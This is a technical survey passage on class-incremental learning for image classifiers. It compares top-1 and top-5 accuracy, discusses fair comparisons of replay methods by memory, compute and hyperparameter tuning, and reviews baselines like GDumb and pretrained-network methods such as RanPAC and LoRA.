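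The 2020 study divides each method's shortfall by the gap between joint training's accuracy and 100%, which is meant to put its datasets on a common scale. The closer joint training is to 100%, the more a given shortfall counts. On CIFAR-100, joint training reaches 91.2%, so BiC's shortfall of 2.4 points becomes 0.27. On a dataset of faces, where joint training reaches 99.2%, a shortfall of only 1.9 points becomes 2.4 and counts almost nine times as much in the study's overall score.

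### What fills the five places

Suppose a network learns to recognize maples and then oaks, and it ranks "oak" first and "maple" second for a photo of a maple. This prediction is wrong under top-1 accuracy but correct under top-5. If "maple" falls to 40th place, the prediction is wrong under both. Top-5 accuracy can therefore distinguish a mild misranking, which a small correction might fix, from more severe forgetting.

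How much top-5 accuracy shows about old classes depends on the number of new classes. A network with strong recency bias may score every new class above every old one. If the latest task had ten classes, new classes fill all five places, and top-5 accuracy on old images is zero however well the network still ranks the old classes among themselves. If the latest task had two classes, they fill only two places, and an old image counts as correct whenever its class is among the three highest-scoring old ones.

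Suppose the network does this for 60% of old images. After the last task of CIFAR-100, its top-5 accuracy would be about 61% with two classes per task, but at most 10% with ten. Its top-1 accuracy would be at most 2% with two classes per task and at most 10% with ten. Which split appears to have caused more forgetting can therefore depend on the measure, even though the network ranks the old classes equally well in both.

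### Near misses and deeper losses on ImageNet-1000

Huang, Chang and Huang (2025), in *DPFormer*, list both measures for several methods on ImageNet-1000, in ten tasks of 100 classes. DPFormer, their own method, is a transformer that learns vectors to represent each class and task, and it also replays stored images. DyTox+ is an earlier transformer that adds a vector and a classifier per task, and Simple-DER is a smaller relative of Yan and colleagues' method. The last column follows from the two before it. It gives the share of top-1 errors in which the correct class was in second to fifth place:

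$$\frac{\text{top-5} - \text{top-1}}{100 - \text{top-1}}$$

| Method | Average top-1 | Average top-5 | Last top-1 | Last top-5 | Near misses among errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 38.4 | 63.7 | 22.7 | 44.0 | 28% |
| Weight aligning | 65.7 | 86.6 | 55.6 | 81.1 | 57% |
| Simple-DER | 66.6 | 85.6 | 59.2 | 80.8 | 53% |
| DER, unpruned | 68.8 | 88.2 | 60.2 | 82.9 | 57% |
| DyTox+ | 71.3 | 88.6 | 63.3 | 84.5 | 58% |
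| DPFormer | 76.1 | 92.4 | 66.1 | 88.2 | 65% |
| Joint training, transformer | – | – | 73.6 | 90.6 | 64% |

The share of errors that are near misses, meaning the correct class is still in the top five, is more informative than the difference between top-5 and top-1 accuracy. That difference does not measure forgetting, since it is 17 points for joint training, which has forgotten nothing, and 21 points for iCaRL, which has forgotten a great deal. When iCaRL is wrong, the correct class is usually outside the top five. DPFormer makes more errors than the jointly trained network, but about the same share of them are near misses.

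The top-1 figures in the iCaRL row probably come from a later run, because Rebuffi and colleagues used top-5 on ImageNet. The same numbers already appear in Yan and colleagues' table. *SS-IL* (2020) reran iCaRL with a softmax loss in place of its yes-or-no outputs, using the same number of tasks and stored images, and got averages of 53.1% top-1 and 77.4% top-5. Some of the apparent severe forgetting in the table may therefore come from the original training recipe.

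### Does the ranking of methods change?

In the table above, the ranking changes once between top-1 and top-5. Simple-DER has higher average and final top-1 accuracy than weight aligning, but lower top-5 accuracy. The final top-5 difference is only 0.3 points, and the numbers come from different papers.

*SS-IL* offers a better test because it compares six replay methods using the same ImageNet-1000 task sequences and type of network. EEIL, the method from *End-to-End Incremental Learning*, retrains the network on a balanced set of images after each task. IL2M raises the scores of old classes using statistics recorded when those classes were new. SS-IL computes the softmax separately for old and new classes, so training on new images cannot lower the scores of old classes. The table gives average accuracy with 10,000 stored images.

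| Method | 10 tasks, top-1 | 10 tasks, top-5 | 20 tasks, top-1 | 20 tasks, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 45.8 | 73.3 | 44.5 | 71.3 |
| IL2M | 48.4 | 75.3 | 45.6 | 71.8 |
| iCaRL | 50.5 | 75.1 | 44.8 | 69.7 |
| EEIL | 55.6 | 80.4 | 51.0 | 75.9 |
| BiC | 56.4 | 78.9 | 48.5 | 69.4 |
| SS-IL | 64.5 | 86.4 | 58.8 | 82.9 |

With ten tasks, BiC beats EEIL on top-1 but not on top-5. With 20 tasks, BiC is third on top-1 and last on top-5, leading plain replay by 4.0 points on top-1 but trailing it by 1.9 on top-5. In the three other ImageNet settings that *SS-IL* tested, the two measures rank all six methods identically, and SS-IL comes first in all five settings. The ImageNet organisers found that the choice of measure made no difference. Here, that holds for large leads, but not always for the order of the methods behind the winner.

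Distillation probably explains part of BiC's weak top-5 result. In another experiment, with ten tasks and 20,000 stored images, *SS-IL* added two kinds of distillation to replay without correcting the bias towards new classes:

| Training | Average top-1 | Average top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 53.6 | 78.8 |
| With distillation over all old classes together | 54.7 | 77.3 |
| With distillation within each old task separately | 56.8 | 81.8 |

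Distilling all the old classes together, as BiC does, raised top-1 accuracy but lowered top-5. *SS-IL* attributes this to the earlier network's bias towards its latest task, which distillation passes on. Classes from older tasks then fall further down the ranking, often out of the top five. Distilling within each task separately can't pass on a bias between tasks, and it improved both measures.

The same experiment shows that new classes push old ones out of the top five in practice. Adding BiC's correction to the network with joint distillation raised top-1 from 54.7% to 63.3% and top-5 from 77.3% to 84.3%. The correction rescales the scores of all new classes together, so it doesn't change the order of the old classes and can bring one into the top five only by moving new classes below it. Much of the seven-point top-5 gain must come from this, although a corrected network also provides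 better targets for the next round of distillation.

Top-5 accuracy can also hide a real loss. Yan and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet-100 with half the classes in the first task. Pruning the network lowered final top-1 accuracy from 74.9% to 72.1%, while top-5 rose slightly, from 91.3% to 91.6%. On ImageNet-1000, the pruned network finished 3.0 points ahead of weight aligning in top-1 accuracy and 0.8 points ahead in top-5. Yan and colleagues suggest that top-5 is less sensitive to forgetting because it tolerates slightly inaccurate predictions.

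### What papers report now

Top-1 has become the usual measure. Huang and colleagues reported both top-1 and top-5 for ImageNet in 2025, but several papers from 2026 define their scores by top-1 alone, including *TAP* (2026), which covers nine datasets, and *Dual-Mode Low-Rank Learner with Bridge-Prototype Ensemble for Vision-Language Class-Incremental Learning* (2026). *Dually Constrained Parameter Projection for Continual Learning* (2026) describes top-1 as part of the standard protocol. *Quantum-Gated Task-interaction Knowledge Distillation for Pre-trained Model-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) says it follows iCaRL's benchmark, yet it uses top-1 throughout, including on two datasets derived from ImageNet. Its five datasets have between 50 and 200 classes, few enough for chance to inflate early top-5 scores.

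Some papers report "accuracy" without saying whether it is top-1 or top-5. *Grow, Assess, Compress* (2026), for example, lists Yan and colleagues' method at 67.0% on ImageNet-100 after ten tasks. That is close to the 66.7% top-1 that Yan and colleagues reported and far from their 87.5% top-5, so the measure must be top-1. A reader who doesn't check could compare iCaRL's average of 63.7% on ImageNet-1000, which is top-5, with weight aligning's 65.7%, which is top-1, and conclude that the methods are nearly equal. Huang and colleagues list figures for both measures, and weight aligning leads by 27 points on top-1 and 23 on top-5.

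## What makes a comparison of replay methods fair?

A fair comparison gives every method the same memory, computation and tuning. Even when two methods are evaluated with the same measure on the same split, one may have stored several times as much data, trained for longer, or had its settings chosen on the test images. A fair comparison also includes simple baselines, because a method can outperform other published methods and still be no better than plain replay.

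### The same number of images

Researchers either fix the buffer's total size and divide it among the classes seen so far, or store a fixed number of examples per class, so the buffer grows as classes are added. Zhou and colleagues use a fixed total in their 2023 survey because they consider a growing buffer impractical in a real system.

On CIFAR-100, a replay method tested with a fixed total of 2,000 stored images has an advantage over one tested with a quota of 20 per class, even though both rules end with 2,000 images. In the second of ten tasks, the network replays 2,000 old images under the fixed total and 200 under the quota. Over the nine tasks that use replay, the averages are 2,000 and 1,000. The advantage especially affects average incremental accuracy, which gives early tasks the same weight as the last.

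Buffer size matters even more. *Forget Forgetting* (Cho, Moon and colleagues, 2025) tested the same methods on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, with between 20 and 400 stored images per class. Three of the methods enlarge the network. DER (Yan and colleagues' method) adds a whole network for every task, MEMO adds only new late layers, and FOSTER doubles the network's size. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five runs.

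| Method | 20 per class | 80 per class | 200 per class | 400 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 48.6 | 63.8 | 71.6 | 75.7 |
| iCaRL | 50.0 | 64.8 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| BiC | 53.7 | 64.7 | 69.2 | 72.5 |
| Weight aligning | 61.3 | 66.2 | 71.4 | 73.8 |
| MEMO | 62.0 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 75.6 |
| DER | 64.0 | 70.1 | 74.6 | 75.6 |
| FOSTER | 66.2 | 67.7 | 73.5 | 77.3 |

(These are probably averages over the ten stages, although the paper describes them as measured after the final one. Many exceed the 68.6% that Rebuffi and colleagues' joint training reached on all 100 classes.)

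Weight aligning leads plain replay by 12.7 points with 20 images per class and by 2.4 points with 80. The two are level with 200, and plain replay leads by 1.9 points with 400. A ranking found with one buffer size is therefore poor evidence of the ranking with another. Plain replay gains about eight points per doubling of the buffer at the small end of the table and four at the large end. If a paper's own method has twice the buffer of a rival, the larger buffer alone could account for a lead of several points.

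The number of stored images is only a rough measure of memory, because images vary in size. *Memory Replay with Data Compression for Continual Learning* (2022) compresses the exemplars to fit more of them into the same number of bytes. On ImageNet-100 in 25 phases, with storage equal to 2,000 original images, this raised LUCIR's average incremental accuracy from 65.7% to 72.0%. With compression and half that storage, LUCIR still reached 68.2%. Comparing buffers by number of images would make the compressed one look unfairly large, even when it uses no more bytes.

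### Counting stored networks as memory

A method that keeps a network from every task also uses memory, and papers usually leave it out of the count. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Model or 603 Exemplars*, convert networks into images. The 32-layer network common on CIFAR-100 has 463,504 weights of four bytes each, and an uncompressed CIFAR image takes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 bytes, so one network costs as much as

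$$\frac{463{,}504 \times 4}{3{,}072} \approx 603 \text{ images}$$

After 20 tasks of five classes each, DER stores 20 networks and 2,000 images, which together take up 41.22 megabytes. Plain replay needs only one network, so it can use the memory of the other 19 to store about 11,466 more images, for a total of 13,466, more than a quarter of the training set.

Zhou and colleagues gave every method the same memory as DER and ran several tests. The table gives last accuracy in percent. Weight aligning stored as many images as plain replay, while MEMO, their own method, stored fewer images and used a larger network.

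| Test | Images for plain replay | Plain replay | Weight aligning | DER | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks of 5 | 13,466 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 57.3 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks of 10 | 7,431 | 55.6 | 59.3 | 60.3 | 62.0 |
| ImageNet-100, 50 classes, then 10 tasks of 5 | 4,970 | 51.3 | 58.0 | 70.3 | 71.5 |
| ImageNet-1000, 10 tasks of 100 | 22,672 | 39.4 | 43.2 | 58.3 | 57.4 |

In the 20-task test, plain replay with extra memory beats DER by 1.5 points. With the usual memory of 2,000 images, plain replay reached only 38.7% on the same split in the group's 2023 survey, so the extra memory adds about 20 points. However, DER is still far ahead on both ImageNet datasets.

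Much of this difference comes from how many images fit in the memory used by one network. On CIFAR-100, each added network takes as much memory as 603 images, or 30% of a 2,000-image buffer. ImageNet images are 49 times larger, so the usual 18-layer network takes only as much memory as 297 of them. That is 1.5% of the 20,000 images in the ImageNet-1000 buffer, so plain replay gains little from using that memory for images instead. Adding networks is a good use of memory when images are large, but a poor one when images are small and there are many tasks.

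The comparison also depends on total memory. On CIFAR-100 with 7.6 megabytes, DER can fit ten networks only if each has just two convolutional layers, and it then does worse than methods that use their memory to store images. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend plotting accuracy against memory and comparing the areas under the curves. The result still depends on which range of memory a researcher plots.

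The figure of 603 assumes raw pixels and four-byte weights. Compressing the images would favour plain replay, and storing weights in two bytes would favour DER. The count also leaves out the previous network, or a record of its outputs, which weight aligning needs during training. These details could easily reverse the 1.5-point gap in the 20-task test, but not the 15-point gap on ImageNet-1000.

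### The same amount of training

Methods with equal memory can still differ in how much computation they use. Calculating a network's gradients takes about twice as long as calculating its outputs, so an ordinary training step takes about three times as long as calculating the outputs alone. Distillation also needs the old network's outputs on the same images, which makes each step about a third longer.

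*Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) penalizes slower methods. Images arrive at a fixed rate, whether or not the network has finished training on the last batch. Plain replay is just fast enough to train on every batch. A method that needs *k* times as much computation trains on only one batch in *k*, and an outdated version of its network makes the predictions in the meantime.

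| Method | What it adds to plain replay | Relative cost | Share of batches used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | – | 1 | all |
| ACE | a loss that treats new and stored images differently | 1 | all |
| Learning without Forgetting | distillation | 4/3 | 3/4 |
| RWalk | a penalty on changes to important weights | 2 | 1/2 |
| MIR | selection of the stored images to replay | 5/2 | 2/5 |
| PoLRS | three copies of the network, to adjust the learning rate | 3 | 1/3 |
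| GSS | selection of the images to store | 6 | 1/6 |

Plain replay did best. Ghunaim and colleagues also slowed the stream of images until the methods that need more computation could use every image, and let plain replay use the same amount of computation on extra stored images. Plain replay still did best. Skipped batches therefore can't be the whole explanation, and ACE did worse than plain replay even though it skipped none.

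This test measures speed more than forgetting. The dataset has 39 million photographs in chronological order, and the network must predict where each was taken. The score is the network's accuracy on each new batch before it trains on that batch. A network could do well by following recent trends and forgetting old ones.

*Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) included a true class-incremental test. The network started out trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with all 1.2 million of those images in memory, and was then trained on 1,000 new classes in 20 steps of 60,000 images. It could store every image, but each step allowed only 400 updates on batches of 1,500, or 600,000 images in total. This total equalled 40% of the stored data by the fifth step and 25% by the last.

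Within that budget, the researchers tried seven ways of choosing images, four distillation losses and several corrections to the output layer. None of them beat drawing images uniformly from everything stored so far. The gap grew as the budget shrank, and the result also held with 200 steps instead of 20. The only method that came close was training a small part of the network, which required a strong pretrained network.

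The finding is broad, based on experiments that took more than 1,500 hours of GPU time, but it does not show that the methods fail at their original purpose. Most of them are meant to make up for a shortage of images from old classes, and these experiments had no such shortage. Bias correction, for example, has less to correct when the training data contain as many images of old classes as of new ones.

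### Is a small buffer realistic?

Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues chose their setting because storage is cheap. They estimate that storing CLEAR, a large continual-learning dataset, costs at most six cents a month, while one training run on it costs about $100. Cho and colleagues make the same argument using 2024 cloud prices. Storing a terabyte costs less than $25 a month, while a machine with eight A100 processors can cost over $30 an hour. At that storage price, keeping all of CIFAR-100 would cost less than half a cent a month.

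Cho and colleagues therefore propose studying buffers large enough to prevent most forgetting when retraining on all the data would take too much compute. Their results support half of the argument. With 200 stored images per class, plain replay matches most of the more complex methods that do not enlarge the network, and FOSTER takes four to five times as long to train.

But a large buffer also makes replay itself slower. If the network passes over all its images equally often, the work for ten tasks of CIFAR-100 adds up as follows:

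| Stored images per class | Images in one pass at each of the ten stages | Share of full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59,000 | 21% |
| 200 | 140,000 | 51% |
| 400 | 230,000 | 84% |
| 500 (everything) | 275,000 | 100% |

With 400 stored images per class, most of the saving in computation is gone. Cheap storage reduces the computation needed for learning only if the network trains on a limited sample of the stored images, as in the experiment by Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues.

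Cho and colleagues argue that with a large buffer, the main problem becomes a reduced ability to learn new classes rather than forgetting. In the tenth task, new images make up 74% of the training data when the buffer stores 20 images per class, but only 12% when it stores 400. With the larger buffer, the training data look much like those of the previous task, so the network changes little. Cho and colleagues found that accuracy on new tasks falls as the buffer grows. Part of that fall probably comes from the loss of recency bias, as with the similar result of He and colleagues.

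Better evidence comes from comparing plain replay with a network that starts from scratch at every task and trains on the same images. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Stored images per class | 20 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 48.6 | 66.1 | 71.6 | 73.3 | 75.7 |
| New network for each task | 46.2 | 64.7 | 70.0 | 76.0 | 78.9 |

With up to 200 images per class, it helps to continue from the old network, which retains something from images that are no longer stored. With 300 or more, the old network is a worse starting point than random weights. Recency bias can't explain that, because both networks train on the same mix of old and new images.

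Cho and colleagues' remedy moves the less important weights partway back to their values before the task, then averages the weights over the rest of training. With 400 images per class, it reached 77.7%, two points above plain replay with similar compute. Most of the gain came from the averaging. In a separate experiment, the partial reset alone scored 75.0%, slightly below plain replay, so the method's success is weak evidence for their diagnosis.

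Defenders of small buffers argue that price is not the only limit on storage. *FETCH* (2024) notes that licences and privacy can rule out saving raw images, and stores compressed data instead. The 2023 survey argues that class-incremental methods should also run on small devices, and therefore recommends comparing them at several memory sizes.

Privacy rules such as those for hospitals are a reason to store no data at all, so the limited memory of small devices is a better justification for a small buffer. The usual 2,000 images take up about 6 megabytes on CIFAR-100 and 287 on ImageNet-100, which could be too much for a cheap sensor. Such a device would also have a slow processor, so a paper that uses this justification should report computation as well. For a company that trains in a data centre and may keep its data, critics are right that a 2,000-image limit has little to do with the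 actual costs.

### Tuning on one dataset and testing on another

Every method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate or the weight of a distillation loss. Researchers usually try many combinations on the full sequence of tasks, pick the best, and report its accuracy on the same sequence. Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, object that nobody could do this in practice, because the data needed to retrain on the first task are gone by the time the last task arrives. They also list papers that chose settings directly on the test images, including the ones that introduced BiC, weight aligning, PODNet and DER.

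Their alternative has two phases. First, they try 30 random combinations of settings for each method, each with five class orders. Then they run the best combination, unchanged, on different classes with the same number and size of tasks. In total, they ran more than 8,000 experiments, some on pretrained networks.

In one test, each phase used 100 ImageNet classes split into ten tasks, with 2,000 stored images. The two phases had no classes in common. Each cell gives last accuracy and then average incremental accuracy, in percent.

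| Method | Classes used for tuning | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 44.8, 59.9 | 44.3, 61.5 |
| iCaRL | 42.6, 61.3 | 42.4, 63.4 |
| BiC | 54.2, 67.3 | 58.8, 71.8 |
| Weight aligning | 54.7, 69.5 | 59.9, 72.9 |
| PODNet | 55.4, 68.7 | 57.5, 71.8 |
| DER | 63.3, 72.9 | 70.2, 77.1 |
| FOSTER | 58.4, 72.0 | 61.5, 68.4 |
| MEMO | 57.9, 71.3 | 61.9, 71.4 |

Most scores are higher on the new classes, which were evidently easier, so only the order of the methods is informative. On average accuracy, FOSTER drops from second place to sixth and MEMO from third to fifth. Cha and Cho conclude that much of the reported lead of recent methods comes from tuning on the test sequence. But on last accuracy, MEMO and FOSTER are second and third on the new classes, ahead of every older method except DER. This test therefore supports the narrower conclusion that neither is better than DER when the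 settings are not tuned on the test sequence.

The evidence against the newest methods is mixed in the other tests too. BEEF, another recent method that enlarges the network, often failed to train, but it matched DER when the first task contained half of the ImageNet classes. MEMO lost most when the type of image changed. With settings chosen on CIFAR classes and half the classes in the first task, its last accuracy was 3 points higher than that of weight aligning on other CIFAR classes but 10 points lower on ImageNet classes.

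Thirty random trials also cover the settings of a simple method more thoroughly than those of a complicated one. Plain replay has seven settings in this study and FOSTER has 13, so the search was more likely to miss FOSTER's best combination. The comparison may therefore understate how well FOSTER can perform, but anyone using it would have the same difficulty finding good settings.

The study also shows how much leaving a method untuned can distort a comparison. Cha and Cho ran each method on the first set of classes with both its original and its tuned settings. Tuning raised BiC's last accuracy from 39.6% to 54.2%, but DER's only from 62.0% to 63.3%, so DER's lead over BiC shrank from 22 points to 9. Researchers who tune their own method but run the others with their published settings can report a lead of this size even if their method is no better.

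Fixing one source of unfairness can leave another in place. Cha and Cho gave every method the same number of stored images but did not count DER's stored networks towards its memory budget, though they criticised how fast DER grows. In the memory-aligned test on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, MEMO could store 3,312 images and DER 2,000, and MEMO performed better. No study here equalised memory, computation and tuning together.

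### Plain replay and GDumb as baselines

Plain replay uses the same buffer as the elaborate methods but none of their other components, so the difference in accuracy measures what those additions contribute. In the results above, the difference ranges from 13 points for weight aligning with 20 images per class to below zero with 400. When plain replay matches an elaborate method, the additions do not help under those conditions, though they may still help with a smaller buffer.

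*GDumb*, a 2020 baseline by Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, stores images in a buffer as they arrive but does not train on them at that point. When the buffer is full and a class has less than its equal share, a new image of that class replaces a random image from the class with the most stored images. When it needs to make predictions, GDumb trains a new network from scratch on the buffer alone. No network carries over from one stage to the next, so there is no earlier learning to forget.

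Prabhu, Torr and Dokania compared GDumb with published results in ten types of test, using the same training settings throughout. One type split CIFAR-10 into five tasks, and most methods received each new image only once. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

| Method | 200 stored images | 500 stored images | 1,000 stored images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 16.8 | 17.1 | 17.5 |
| iCaRL | 28.6 | 33.7 | 32.4 |
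| Plain replay | 27.5 | 33.1 | 41.3 |
| MIR | 29.8 | 40.0 | 47.6 |
| GDumb | 35.0 | 45.8 | 61.3 |

With a buffer of 500 images, GDumb trained only on those 500 and still did better than the other methods, which trained on tens of thousands. What the other methods learned from images outside the buffer did not make up for their less effective use of the images in it. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024) describes GDumb's central claim as being that the latest buffer is enough to recover the accuracy of these methods, so they gain nothing by trying to retain what they learned from other images.

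That claim does not hold for class-incremental learning in general. One comparison split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks, stored 2,000 images, and let methods pass over each task many times. GDumb reached a final accuracy of 24.1%, compared with 42.9% for iCaRL and 46.9% for BiC. A network can't learn good features from scratch with 20 images per class. The gap of about 20 points roughly measures how much iCaRL and BiC retain from images they no longer have.

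Another result seems to contradict this one. In a test that starts with 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and adds the rest one at a time, with 20 stored images per class, GDumb averaged 58.4%, ahead of BiC's 47.1% and about level with PODNet. At the end of this test, GDumb has 2,000 images of 100 classes, just as it did when it scored 24.1%. A network trained only on such a buffer seems unlikely to average 58.4%, so GDumb may have started here from the network that had already learned the first 50 classes. If so, the result is weak evidence about training from scratch.

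GDumb also has an advantage in computation. In their supplement, Prabhu, Torr and Dokania report that, with 500 stored CIFAR-10 images, one version reached 28.4% accuracy after eight passes over the buffer and 47.5% after 512. The other methods in the CIFAR-10 table made far fewer passes over their stored images, so some of GDumb's lead comes from longer training on the same data. GDumb trains quickly if a classifier is needed only once, at the end, but it must retrain from scratch whenever someone needs an updated one. In a later paper, Prabhu, with Hammoud and other colleagues, called GDumb "degenerate but well-performing" and blamed the lack of limits on computation.

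The most useful comparison includes both plain replay and GDumb as baselines. If a method beats plain replay but not GDumb, it has improved on a poor use of the buffer. A method that beats GDumb but only equals plain replay retains something from discarded images, but no more than simple replay does. In the experiments of Cho and colleagues, weight aligning with 20 images per class beat a similar pair of baselines. It scored 61.3%, compared with 48.6% for plain replay and 46.2% for a new network trained on the buffer and the current task.

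### What to check in a paper

| Question | What a fair comparison looks like | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How many images does each method store, and under which rule? | The same fixed total, or the same number per class, for every method | A fixed total gives more images in early tasks than a quota with the same final size |
| What else does it store? | A count in bytes that includes networks, features and recorded outputs | A method that keeps one network per task looks cheaper than it is |
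| Does the result hold for other buffer sizes? | At least one small and one large buffer | A large lead at 20 images per class may vanish at 200 |
| How much does training cost? | Equal computation, or reported training time on the same machine | Extra passes or extra networks account for the gain |
| Where do the settings come from? | Other classes or another dataset, with the same number of trials for every method | The paper tunes its own method on the test sequence and runs rivals with old settings |
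| Does it include plain replay? | The same buffer, network and tuning | The figure comes from an older paper with weaker training |
| Does it include training from scratch on the buffer? | The same buffer, with the number of passes stated | Nobody can tell whether the method retains anything from discarded images |

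## Do pretrained networks still forget classes?

A pretrained network can learn new classes without forgetting old ones if its features stay frozen and the method stores an average feature vector for each class. If training continues to change anything the old classes depend on, the network can still forget them. Many class-incremental methods now start from ViT-B/16, a transformer with about 84 million weights that turns an image into 768 features. It comes pretrained on ImageNet-1000 or on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes.

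### Frozen features and class averages

The simplest method passes all training images of a class through the frozen network and stores the average of their features. It assigns a test image to the class whose average is closest in direction to the image's features. iCaRL uses the same rule but has to recompute its averages from stored images whenever its network changes. A frozen network avoids this because its features stay the same. To add oaks, the program computes one new average and leaves the maple average unchanged. Each average has 768 four-byte numbers and takes up 3,072 bytes, the same as one CIFAR-100 image.

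Some maple photos may lie closer to the new oak average than to the maple average, so accuracy on maples can still fall, but only because the test has become harder.

### RanPAC step by step

McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *RanPAC*, get more out of nearly fixed features:

1. Add small trainable modules to the frozen network and train them on the first task only, using a temporary output layer. Then discard that layer and freeze the modules.
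2. Draw a random matrix *R* that turns the 768 features φ(*x*) into 10,000 numbers, and keep it fixed.
3. For each training image, compute *h*(*x*) = max(0, *R*φ(*x*)), which sets negative entries to zero.
4. Add the result to two running sums, one over all images and one over the images of class *k*:

$$G = \sum_{x} h(x)\,h(x)^\top, \qquad c_k = \sum_{x \in k} h(x)$$

5. Score a test image for each class, where λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable:

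$$s_k(x) = h(x)^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1} c_k$$

The vector *c_k* is the class average multiplied by the number of images in the class. Averages of pretrained features tend to be similar, and the inverse of *G* reduces the influence of what they share. On the training images of ImageNet-R, this correction alone raised accuracy from 64% to 75%. The random numbers help because step 3 combines features in nonlinear ways. When McDonnell and colleagues left out the nonlinearity, even a very large *R* did not improve accuracy.

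Adding a class changes *G* and therefore the scores of old classes. But the formula is the exact solution of ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) for all the images seen so far, and its sums don't depend on the order of their terms. With the same features and λ, the output layer after ten tasks is therefore identical to one fitted to all classes at once. Step 1 does depend on task order, because the first task's classes affect the modules.

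The table gives final accuracy in percent after ten tasks, without stored images.

| Version | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Class averages only | 83.4 | 61.2 |
| With the correction by *G* | 87.0 | 67.6 |
| With the correction and random features | 89.0 | 71.8 |
| With the correction and first-task training | 90.6 | 73.9 |
| Full RanPAC | 92.2 | 77.9 |
| Joint training of an output layer on frozen features | 87.9 | 72.0 |
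| Joint training of the whole network | 93.8 | 86.6 |

RanPAC comes within two points of full joint training on CIFAR-100 but is almost nine points below it on ImageNet-R. Since its output layer forgets nothing, the remaining gap must come mostly from features that cannot adapt to later classes.

A method that stores no images can still use a lot of memory. At four bytes each, the 100 million entries in *G* take up 400 megabytes, more than 60 times as much as 2,000 CIFAR-100 images. McDonnell and colleagues note that fewer random features would also work.

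Momeni, Xiao and Liu (2025), in *AnaCP*, adapt the features to every task without gradient training. They move the class averages apart, then use ridge regression to compute a projection that moves each image's features towards its class's new average. They then fit a classifier to feature vectors sampled from stored statistics of each class, which is a form of generative replay. They report accuracy similar to that of joint training.

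When Cha and Cho chose settings on one set of classes and tested on another, RanPAC did best in most cases but was unstable on some tasks. EASE, a newer method that had matched RanPAC on the tuning classes, often did worse.

### Where forgetting gets back in

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each pretrained weight matrix fixed and trains a small addition to it, the product *BA* of two thin matrices. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 10, *B* and *A* together have 15,360 entries, compared with 589,824 in the full matrix. *When One Adapter Speaks for Many* (2026) adds such pairs to two matrices in each of the network's 12 blocks, for a total of about 369,000 trainable parameters.

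A program can train a new pair for each task and freeze it afterwards. In the cumulative version that *Distribution-Conditioned Task Routing for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) describes, all the pairs then act on every image, so after *t* tasks the weight matrix is

$$W = W_0 + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + \dots + B_tA_t$$

Earlier pairs stay fixed, but each new pair still shifts the features of a maple photo, so the old output weights may no longer fit those features.

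The alternative is to activate only the pairs that suit the image, which requires inferring its task. *The Geometry Is the Memory* (2026) infers the task by estimating how likely the image is under each one. With CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, the method almost always ranked the correct task first. With ImageNet-R split into ten tasks, its errors were spread across all the tasks. Activating the wrong pairs can make an old class unrecognisable even though its own pairs are intact.

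Prompt methods train extra vectors that enter the transformer along with the image. L2P, DualPrompt and CODA-Prompt select or mix these vectors to suit each image. They also train an ordinary output layer, which can develop a recency bias. *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse* (Yi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaced that layer with class averages. On ImageNet-R in 40 tasks of five classes, this raised final accuracy from 58.7% to 67.5% for DualPrompt and from 60.3% to 68.7% for CODA-Prompt. On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, it lowered both by less than a point. The trained layer therefore seems to reduce accuracy most over long sequences of small tasks, although the two tests also used different datasets.

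Yi and colleagues also measured how the features of the first task's classes changed shape during later tasks, after removing simple shifts, rotations and changes of scale. On CIFAR-100, the difference rose towards 0.35 to 0.40, where they count values up to 0.1 as nearly linear. Class averages stored early therefore go out of date too. To correct for this, they keep about 19 images per class and track how their features move. With DualPrompt on CIFAR-100, this raised final accuracy from 83.0% to 85.6%.

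With very small tasks, training can fail completely. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* tested a pretrained ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100 with two classes in the first task and one in each later task. The three prompt methods ended with accuracies between 2.3% and 2.6%, while a classifier using class averages from the same network reached 78.3%. Forgetting may not be the only cause. If the softmax covers only the current task's classes, a lone class always gets a probability of 1, so the network learns nothing from it.

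### Results with and without stored images

Yi and colleagues compare replay methods with SEMA, which adds adapters (small trainable modules) as needed. All the methods use ViT-B/16 and ten tasks, but the replay figures come from a 2024 paper. The results for SD-LoRA, a 2025 LoRA method, come from *MLoRA* (2026). Each cell gives last accuracy followed by average incremental accuracy, in percent.

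| Method | Stored images per class | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 20 | 73.9, 82.5 | 60.7, 72.4 |
| MEMO | 20 | 75.8, 84.1 | 66.6, 74.8 |
| DER | 20 | 77.9, 86.0 | 74.3, 80.5 |
| FOSTER | 20 | 84.9, 89.9 | 74.5, 81.3 |
| SEMA | 0 | 88.2, 92.6 | 73.8, 80.5 |
| SD-LoRA | 0 | 88.0, 92.5 | 77.3, 82.0 |
| SEMA with the remedy of Yi and colleagues | about 19, for tracking only | 90.6, 94.3 | 76.0, 81.7 |

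On CIFAR-100, both methods without stored images beat all four replay methods. But the replay methods were designed for training from scratch and differ from the other two in much more than their buffers, so this result doesn't show that replay is useless on pretrained networks. A better test adds stored images to a method that doesn't need them. *Mind the Gap* (2025) did this with a method built on CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, and found that 2,000 stored samples improved it.

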